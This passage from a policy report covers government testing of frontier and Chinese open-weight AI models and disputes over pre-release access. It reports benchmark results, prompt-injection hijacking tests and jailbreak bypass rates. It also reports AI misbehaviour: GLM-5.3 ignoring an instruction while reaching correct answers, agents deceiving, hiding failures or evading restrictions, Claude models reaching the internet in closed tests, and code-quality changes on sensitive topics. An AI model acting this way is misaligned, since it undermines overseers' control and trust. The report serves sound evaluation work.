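That privilege did not extend to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released to approved partners on 1 September. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a Financial Times report that AISI had not received the model before launch, although comparable American organisations had. The FT said this had never happened with a major model before. AISI later published a letter saying Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. ENISA, which had just started testing Mythos 5, did not have the newer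 model either.

Anthropic's reason for withholding the model is less certain. The company gave no public explanation, though it said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which also relays the FT, reports that some British officials suspected the US had asked Anthropic to withhold the model but could not confirm it. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in the same month, so at least one American developer was giving the British access at that point.

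By late September, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the US government had reviewed them, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Stan quotes the explanation "because they're American companies". Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) gives a fuller reason, that the administration wanted to secure American systems before developers shared the models with partners. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

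LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* treats the request as the cause of Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1. Anthropic released the model more than three weeks before the press reported the request, so this is possible only if the request was made well before those reports or if there was an earlier request.

The security argument for an American review first has some merit. A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software is dangerous until somebody repairs them, and sharing it more widely before release adds to the risk of theft. But delaying AISI's access does not by itself delay the release, so if the American review took all the time before launch, British testers would receive the model on the same day as everyone else.

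The order of review also matters because the American testers have less money than the British ones. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that CAISI, which the government recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has an annual budget of $10 million. That is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. CAISI no longer publishes its research, so other governments cannot read its findings while they wait. The National Security Agency and other departments also have expertise, but they are even less likely to publish their findings.

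In October, the White House reversed its request after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to a Telegraph report cited by LBC. Narayan then said publicly that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all, so his statement does not show whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him as saying that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

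Critics drew different lessons from the dispute over Mythos 5.1. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute that depends on developers volunteering "has no teeth" and called for mandatory testing. A British law requiring tests would put more pressure on a developer that did not want to cooperate. It would help much less if the American government blocked access, because Britain could ban the model from sale but could not make that government release it for testing.

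Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects more restrictions. He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and may see foreign institutes that want early access as trying to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relied on AISI for more than two years "unserious". The October reversal counts against such a firm prediction, but the access was a favour that took a minister's lobbying to restore, so it is not a secure basis for a testing programme.

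### China's talks on overseas access

Chinese officials have considered restrictions that would go further than the American ones because they would include open weights. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported on 7 July that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai over the previous month to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The sources said the discussions covered closed and open-weight models, including some not yet released, according to The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*.

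The officials also discussed making the leak or theft of proprietary AI a national security crime and limiting who may invest in Chinese AI companies. The sources said there was no decision or timetable, and that any limits might apply only to future models. Z.ai's presence is notable because it published GLM-5.2 during the talks, only three weeks before the report.

Reuters could not establish how the limits would work. A panel of Chinese legal scholars has proposed a scheme with three tiers. Developers of basic tools would only have to file information with the authorities, stronger models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would be for domestic use only. There are no reports that the ministry has adopted this proposal. The threshold for the top tier would matter most to a foreign evaluator, since a model just below it could still appear on Hugging Face after its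 review.

Such a scheme would need new powers. *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy Trivium China, says that Chinese regulators currently have no standard way to block a model before release or to decide who may use it. Trivium thinks Beijing wants the kind of control it has seen Washington exercise over Mythos.

Beijing has reasons both to restrict foreign access to China's strongest models and to allow it. Attackers in the United States who could not get the best American models might use a powerful Chinese one against China. If they used it against a third country, that country might blame Beijing for allowing its release. But Chinese models have won foreign users by being cheap and easy to obtain, and Chinese developers could lose much of that market if their strongest models were available only in China.

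Despite the talks, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, nearly three weeks after the Reuters report. No effective ban therefore covered K3 at the time, but the release does not show what the ministry may decide about later models. A ban would be effective only if it stopped a model before its developer published the weights.

### Testing models that stay at home

Within two weeks of GLM-5.2's release, the security companies Semgrep and Graphistry had tested how well it could find software flaws and investigate attacks, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026). If Beijing restricted a future GLM model to domestic use, neither company would have access to its weights or an API. CAISI and UK AISI would also lack access unless Beijing made an exception for them.

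People whose government cannot test a foreign model might still face its effects. Chatham House notes reports that Anthropic's engineers help the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. A government targeted by such operations would have good reason to test Mythos but would not be allowed to. China's security services could likewise use a model that Chinese law kept from foreigners.

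A model can also harm a foreign country without anyone intending it to. In September, Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during tests that were supposed to be closed. An agent that escapes this way can reach a server in Manchester as easily as one in Ohio, and an export licence does not stop it. Software written with a restricted model's help can also be sold abroad, with any flaws the model introduced.

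Restrictions may also push other countries towards models they can control. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts that American limits will encourage governments to build their own models or rely more on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. If China also kept its best models at home, the open alternatives would be weaker, and evaluators abroad would know less about the strongest American and Chinese systems.

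They could still use the models they have to test their own country's defences. If AISI broke into a British bank's systems with an older model, the bank would know it had a weakness to fix. If the older model failed, the bank would learn little about how safe it was from a stronger model that AISI had never seen.

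## How a foreign model is tested, and what the tests have found

Evaluators who download a Chinese model's weights still have to run it correctly without the developer's help and find a fair way to compare it with American models. In its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI explained how it does both.

### Setting up GLM-5.2

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers. It did not test the model through Z.ai's API or any other hosting service, and warned that such tests might give different results, especially for safeguards.

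CAISI tested the version of GLM-5.2 that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own customers. Developers often compress models this way, which makes them cheaper to run but can make them less accurate. CAISI also used the settings Z.ai recommends, including the maximum amount of reasoning before each answer.

Because a wrong setting can make a strong model look weak, CAISI repeated two tests whose results Z.ai had published, one on graduate-level science and one on competition mathematics, and reproduced Z.ai's scores. This suggested that CAISI had set the model up correctly and that compression had done little to reduce its performance.

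Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of a government technology agency, found that the test set-up strongly affected the score of the next model, GLM-5.3. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), GLM-5.3 at first averaged 0.61 out of 16 points on a hacking test, well below its predecessor's 2.80. The institute found from the logs that the model had never called the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks, so any working attack it had written in those tasks earned nothing. After the institute changed three settings that control how the test software handles the model's reasoning, the average rose to 8.34. The institute noticed the error because it had expected the opposite result, and it might have published the 0.61 score if the model had been unfamiliar.

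### How GLM-5.2 scored

The hacking test in Japan was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that CAISI also used on GLM-5.2. It covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of 16 milestones that the model reaches, from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker likes (arbitrary code execution). GLM-5.2 reached 21.4 per cent, or between three and four milestones per flaw.

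CAISI ran eight other capability benchmarks. The table gives a selection, with scores in percentages.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on known flaws) | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (285 hard hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimated from a subset) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
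| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing reported software bugs) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience (science olympiad problems) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school competition maths) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

GLM-5.2 was far behind the American models on hacking and on PortBench, but level with some of them on science and mathematics questions. The mathematics scores are little help in measuring the gap, because every model got nearly full marks.

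Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, which is older than both.

### Hijacking and refusals

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking by having it act as an office assistant with simulated e-mails, calendar entries and documents, and hiding malicious instructions in them. For each combination of hiding place and malicious task, CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks in practice scenarios and selected the one that worked best. It then used that attack in new scenarios, as a real attacker might, and none of the selected attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

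CAISI also used an automated system that kept generating new attacks on each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of them than other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American models. This second test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, so it is weaker evidence.

GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how CAISI framed the request. The model refused most of the 30 requests for hacking help in which CAISI stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (wordings designed to get past refusals). But when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which state no criminal purpose, it built attacks for up to 300 turns without refusing. Security staff also write exploits, to prove that a flaw is real, so a model that always refused would be less useful to them. But refusals that depend on a stated criminal purpose offer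 very little protection, because a criminal can leave the purpose out.

GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answer was correct, so the result doesn't show how much GLM-5.2 would help someone trying to make a weapon.

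For a company like Airbnb, the hijacking results are more useful than the refusal results, because resistance to hijacking protects whoever runs the model, so they have no reason to remove it. Refusals are meant to restrain that person, who can remove them from downloaded weights. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals in place and described the results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

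### The 400-point scale

CAISI combines the benchmark results into one score per model with item response theory, a method developed for human exams. The method estimates the ability of the students, here the models, together with the difficulty of the questions. A student who answers hard questions correctly is probably more able than one who answers only easy ones, and a question that only the best students answer correctly is probably hard.

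In the version CAISI uses, model *i* has an ability θᵢ and task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The model's probability of solving the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are then e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). If one model is more able than another, its odds are higher by the same factor on every task. CAISI's charts scale ability so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds by ten, so a lead of *d* points multiplies them by 10^(d/400).

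A lead of 200 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by the square root of ten, about 3.2. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so the stronger model's odds are 3.2 to 1, a success rate of about 76 per cent. The same lead would raise a 10 per cent success rate to 26 per cent, but a 90 per cent rate to only 97 per cent.

In the spring of 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and scored it at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 14 times those of V4 Pro. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

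CAISI measures a foreign model's lag by finding when American models reached the same level. V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. Overall, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and on hacking it matched Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. CAISI also estimates a general lag by drawing a straight trend line for each country through the models that beat all their predecessors from that country, then measuring the time between the lines.

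The statistical error in V4 Pro's score is small. CAISI gives a margin of 28 points either way. The American frontier rose by about 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so at that pace 28 points equal about two weeks of progress.

The choice of benchmarks matters much more. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, whereas CAISI says it committed to its list before it had any results. On CAISI's list, V4 Pro did worst on tests DeepSeek had left out, including PortBench and abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. It solved 46 per cent of the puzzles, against 63 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 79 per cent for GPT-5.5.

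A single score also obscures differences between abilities. V4 Pro was one point behind Opus 4.6 on graduate-level science but 14 behind on hacking puzzles, so an average lag is a poor guide to any particular danger. CAISI calculates a separate scale for hacking, probably partly for this reason, but has published none for biology.

### DeepSeek in 2025 and Kimi K3 in 2026

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely as agents on leading American models to follow planted instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing e-mails, ran malware and passed on login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious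 requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

These results no longer describe Chinese models in general. Nine months later, GLM-5.2 resisted all the public hijacking attacks CAISI tried and refused most openly malicious hacking requests. A company that rejected GLM-5.2 because of the DeepSeek report would have relied on a test of a different developer's older model.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 jointly and published their results on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights. They ran only a selection of hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 didn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20.

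The institutes also had K3 attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models.

One success shows that K3 can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to show how often it would. A model that succeeds a third of the time would still have about a 10% chance of succeeding once or not at all in ten attempts. The simulated network is also easier to attack than a real one, because the model starts with access to it, nobody is defending it, there is no penalty for setting off alerts, and the designers built in a path to the goal. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small,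 weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training on another model's answers, could explain why K3 was much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. Moonshot denies using distillation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's public answers would have had few examples of hacking in its training data. The scores fit this explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that Moonshot put less effort into hacking.

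### GLM-5.3

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it was delaying the release of the weights by two weeks because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws. It wanted the time to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all the improvement to further training. The score on ExploitBench more than doubled in two months.

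In its assessment, published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns*. Several testers have now run ExploitBench on the same models, so their scores can be compared.

| Who ran or reported the test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Opus 4.8 |
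|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 21.4% | about 61% (best of three attempts) | 38.1% |
| UK AISI and CAISI, with Kimi K3 | 24% | – | – |
| Z.ai | 24.4% | 54.4% | 40.0% |
| Japan's institute, first set-up | 17.5% | 3.8% | – |
| Japan's institute, corrected set-up | 21.0% | 52.1% | 32.6% |

Apart from the faulty Japanese run, the testers agree that GLM-5.3 is far ahead of GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8, but their exact scores differ. GLM-5.2's scores range from 17.5 to 24.4 per cent, a spread of about 7 points, which is nearly as large as Kimi K3's 8-point lead over it in the joint test. CAISI's score for GLM-5.3 is high partly because CAISI took the best of three attempts at each flaw, while the Japanese institute allowed one.

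In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 achieved the highest level of control on eight of the 41 flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2. 日本時事新聞 reports that all 41 tasks would have cost about $680 at Z.ai's prices. Expense would therefore not deter many attackers.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and Amazon's researchers had found a different way past Claude Fable 5's safeguards in June. But Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models for security risks, got a similar result for GLM-5.3. It asked the model to carry out 13 simulated multi-stage attacks based on real incidents.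 GLM-5.3 refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

Comparisons with American models have given different results. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts and Mythos in 14 per cent, according to Reuters. In Irregular's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, though they were not the same scenarios. GLM-5.3 may have nearly caught up with an American model from the spring but still be far behind one from September.

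### Why estimates of the lag differ

In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. UK AISI compares open-weight models with closed ones, while CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, but so far this has made little difference because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones American. In a third estimate, from the research organisation Epoch AI, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3 matches the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on Epoch's index of hacking ability.

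| Model | Tester | What the tester measured | Closest American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Simulated network attack | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | All domains | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
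| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | Hacking | – | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | Hacking | – | 6–7 months |

CAISI and UK AISI agree closely when they measure similar things. Both found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to Opus 4.6's, using largely different tasks. Most of the disagreement in the table comes from differences in what the model has to do in each test. UK AISI's 70 short tasks each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. In a simulated network attack, the model also has to plan and keep going over many steps. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or had lost track of the plan. UK AISI gives these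 results less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

The estimates for GLM-5.3 probably differ instead because the American frontier advances unevenly. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. A lag of four months puts GLM-5.3 level with the leading models of April, while a lag of six to seven months puts it level with those of January or February, which were much weaker. If GLM-5.3 scores slightly above the April models on one index and slightly below them on another, the estimates can differ by two or three months even though the scores are close.

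A lag is also a poor forecast of when Chinese models will reach the present American level, because it only shows how long ago American models were at the level Chinese models have reached now. UK AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the April jump. Within weeks, GLM-5.3 had come close, at least in Anthropic's tests. The lag is the time a hospital or bank has to repair its systems before the same hacking ability is available for download, so it is safer to plan for the shortest estimate.

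### Whether the comparisons are fair

Only CAISI can run PortBench, because it keeps the tasks private, so Z.ai and DeepSeek can't check whether the test suits American models better. V4 Pro was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 34 behind on PortBench. The wider gap on PortBench could mean that the public test had leaked into V4 Pro's training data, or that PortBench is harder. The objection that PortBench may favor American models is weaker because V4 Pro also trailed on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which an outside foundation wrote, and on hacking puzzles that anyone can look up.

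CAISI's conclusions about cost depended on which American models it used for comparison. In 2025, CAISI announced that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. It based this on one American model that did similar work for 35 per cent less on average. For V4 Pro, CAISI first excluded American models that were significantly weaker or cost significantly more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini remained, and V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. UK AISI compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, its nearest match on short hacking tasks, and found that a solved task cost $0.28 with V4 Pro and $12.50 with Opus 4.5, about 45 times as much. CAISI's method is reasonable for a buyer who wants the cheapest adequate American model, but it can't show how much cheaper a Chinese model is than the expensive American models that many companies use, because it excludes those before making the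 comparison.

CAISI and UK AISI also measured the American models' abilities with the system-level safeguards switched off, although customers use them with the safeguards on. This is the right way to measure how far apart the developers are. But a criminal can't normally get GPT-5.5 without its filters, so he may get more help from a Chinese model that never refuses, even if it is months behind on CAISI's scale.

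For the comparison of safeguards, however, CAISI left the American models' filters on and tested the Chinese models without any, as someone who downloads them would find them. This fairly represents the two kinds of release, but it doesn't show whether Z.ai's models are trained to refuse less than American ones, because part of the difference comes from filters that no downloaded model has.

Political content is the most contentious thing CAISI has measured. In its 2025 evaluation, it found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. President Trump had told CAISI in his AI Action Plan to look for "malign foreign influence", and the finding could matter to a school or newspaper choosing a model. But repeating these narratives is a different kind of harm from helping with hacking, and a test built only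 around the Chinese government's claims can't show whether American models repeat misleading claims from the US government. Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", which makes the security findings easier to dismiss too.

CAISI left political content out of its reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and included results unfavorable to American companies, such as V4 Pro's lower cost. British and Japanese testers have got similar results on hacking, which is the best reason to trust CAISI's hacking results. These testers can no longer check newer work this way, because CAISI has stopped publishing its research.

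### What the tests can miss

A high score may partly reflect what a model memorised in training. The flaws in ExploitBench were public before the test, so a model's training data could have included a published attack. Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that testers had added to open-source programs. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model reproduced the original code from memory, which helped it spot the change. That wouldn't help with code that wasn't in its training data. Irregular has found that closed models do this too, and cutting off internet access doesn't prevent it.

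Irregular then told GLM-5.3 not to output memorised code. Help Net Security reports that the model repeatedly did so anyway and reached the right answers, so a tester who checked only the answers would have missed the violation. A company would want to know this before letting the model act on its systems, because an agent that ignores one instruction in order to finish a task may ignore others. Reuters has counted at least 20 studies and evaluations that describe deception, concealed failures or attempts to get round restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. It found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped its operators' control, although agents at American companies have.

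None of CAISI's tests of V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 was designed to find a backdoor. They could miss even a hidden behaviour with an ordinary trigger. For example, politically sensitive subjects led DeepSeek-R1 to write less secure code in CrowdStrike's tests, but a standard coding benchmark does not include such subjects.

The tests also show how a model behaves when users have not modified it. CAISI did not test a version with the refusals removed. UK AISI says its set-up probably underestimated the open-weight models' abilities slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. Criminals can spend as long as they like trying to do so. Japan's institute therefore warned against concluding that an open-weight model lacks an ability just because it failed to show it under one set of conditions.

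## Testing together and accepting each other's results

Governments worried about the same foreign model can save work by cooperating. They can share their testing methods, run the same tests separately and compare scores, or test jointly, dividing the work and publishing one result. A government can also accept another country's result instead of testing the model itself. An agreement between governments to accept each other's results is called mutual recognition.

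Governments already share methods, run parallel tests and occasionally test models together. No government is publicly known to accept another country's test of a model's dangerous capabilities as a legal substitute for its own. A small country without testers may rely in practice on CAISI's published reports, but it has no right to receive new ones.

### The International Network

Much of the cooperation takes place through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which ten governmental testing bodies launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 (*Mission Statement*, 2024). The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members.

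In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the group's changing priorities. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names that year.

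The network's members have published three joint exercises. In a pilot in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran the same public tests on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. The scores, in percentages, come from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

| Institute | School maths problems | Reading comprehension |
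|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The three institutes exchanged code and logs to find out why their maths scores differed. They traced the gap to how each institute's software extracted the final answer from the model's output, and to how much text each had let the model write. Singapore's score rose by more than 6 points once they had fixed this.

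The American testers' score on the reading test was more than 9 points higher than the British testers' score, though neither team had made a mistake. The Americans told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving their instructions, while the British gave it basic instructions and no examples. The gap was bigger than the one between Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. A government that receives another country's score without the test settings therefore can't tell how much of the score is due to the model.

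### What changes with the language

In the second exercise, published in February 2025, Singapore tested two open-weight models in ten languages, and the other institutes helped translate more than 6,000 prompts and reviewed the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model gave acceptable answers 85.1 per cent of the time on average and the other 73.7 per cent. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though on privacy both models did worse in English than in some other languages. Resistance to jailbreaks was the weakest area.

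Another language model also graded the answers, and it disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. The most common disagreement arose when a tested model gave a warning followed by harmful help, and the grader accepted the answer. One prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The tested model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what the test required. The grader passed this answer, but the human reviewer failed it.

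Local law also affected the results. Canada's reviewers found that a prompt meant to test copyright infringement no longer worked, because it concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. Two countries can therefore disagree on whether a model should have refused a request, even when they agree on what it wrote.

The institutes also tested one of the models on hacking. This time they agreed on their prompts beforehand, which made the review faster than in the pilot. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns against taking the results as a sign that any system is safe to release.

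### Agents and repeated attempts

The third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents, and the United States did not take part. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which the institutes ran in nine languages. An agent passed if it refused a malicious request, ignored a planted instruction or handled an ambiguous task safely. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46 per cent for one model and 23 per cent for the other.

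These rates overstate how dangerous the agents were, because refusing a harmless task or being unable to carry it out also counted as a failure. The sample was small too. Each model attempted 156 tasks once in each language, so a difference of 2 percentage points between languages was about three tasks.

The automated graders did worse than in the language exercise. One disagreed with the human reviewers in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In at least seven English runs, the agent appeared to detect that its environment was simulated, so its behaviour in those runs may not predict how it would handle real bank details.

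Britain led the hacking tests, in which British, EU and Australian testers ran two benchmarks on two open-weight models and changed one setting at a time. They used CAISI's version of one benchmark, although CAISI did not take part. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, significantly reduced one model's success rate but not the other's.

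Neither model gained much from being allowed more than a million tokens per task. That finding may not hold for newer models, which can work usefully for longer. The testers of Kimi K3 allowed it 100 million tokens for its attack on a simulated network.

The most important finding for accepting foreign tests is that a model's success on a task often depends on chance. On the easier benchmark, one model had both successes and failures in its ten attempts at 49 per cent of the tasks, and the other model did at 57 per cent. Two honest testers who each tried such a task once could easily report opposite results. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts but little further over the next five.

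### Who runs the tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each member did in the three exercises. The leading institutes always ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, including phishing and impersonation, but there is no record that it ran a model. There is also no record that Canada, a much richer country, ran one, so a lack of money can't be the whole explanation. The documents don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

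An institute that has only translated prompts and checked answers will find it hard to judge whether another country's result is right. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. They found no joint exercise published after July 2025.

Since then, the network has concentrated on written guidance. It completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators always to score different models' answers the same way. It allows them to prompt each model differently to find out the most it can do, as the American testers did in the pilot's reading test.

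The guidance covers only tests that software can grade. It leaves out attempts to get past a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do something, and the difficulties specific to testing agents. Much of what CAISI and UK AISI have measured in Chinese models falls into these categories. The network plans to address agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

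### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The network had anonymised the models' scores in its reports on languages and agents. When UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026, they went further by publishing a security finding about a named model while governments were still deciding how to respond to it.

The two institutes published all the results jointly and did not say who ran which test. The methods give some indication of what each contributed. The scale that combines hacking scores into a single number is CAISI's, and The Last Ones, the simulated company network, comes from UK AISI. K3's position on the scale was based only on ExploitBench, so the institutes gave it a wider margin of error than the other models.

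A joint result can be weaker evidence than two separate results that agree. If two institutes rely on the same run, a wrong setting would mislead them both. Japan's institute caught an error in its own test of GLM-5.3 because the score looked implausible, but it might have taken a second tester to find a smaller error.

Joint testing has a political advantage, though. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, written for Just Security by a former head of AI diplomacy, argues that Beijing would find it harder to dismiss restrictions as American protectionism if several governments had produced the evidence. It proposes standing joint assessments among close partners, with invitations to testers from outside the network, including India, Israel and Taiwan.

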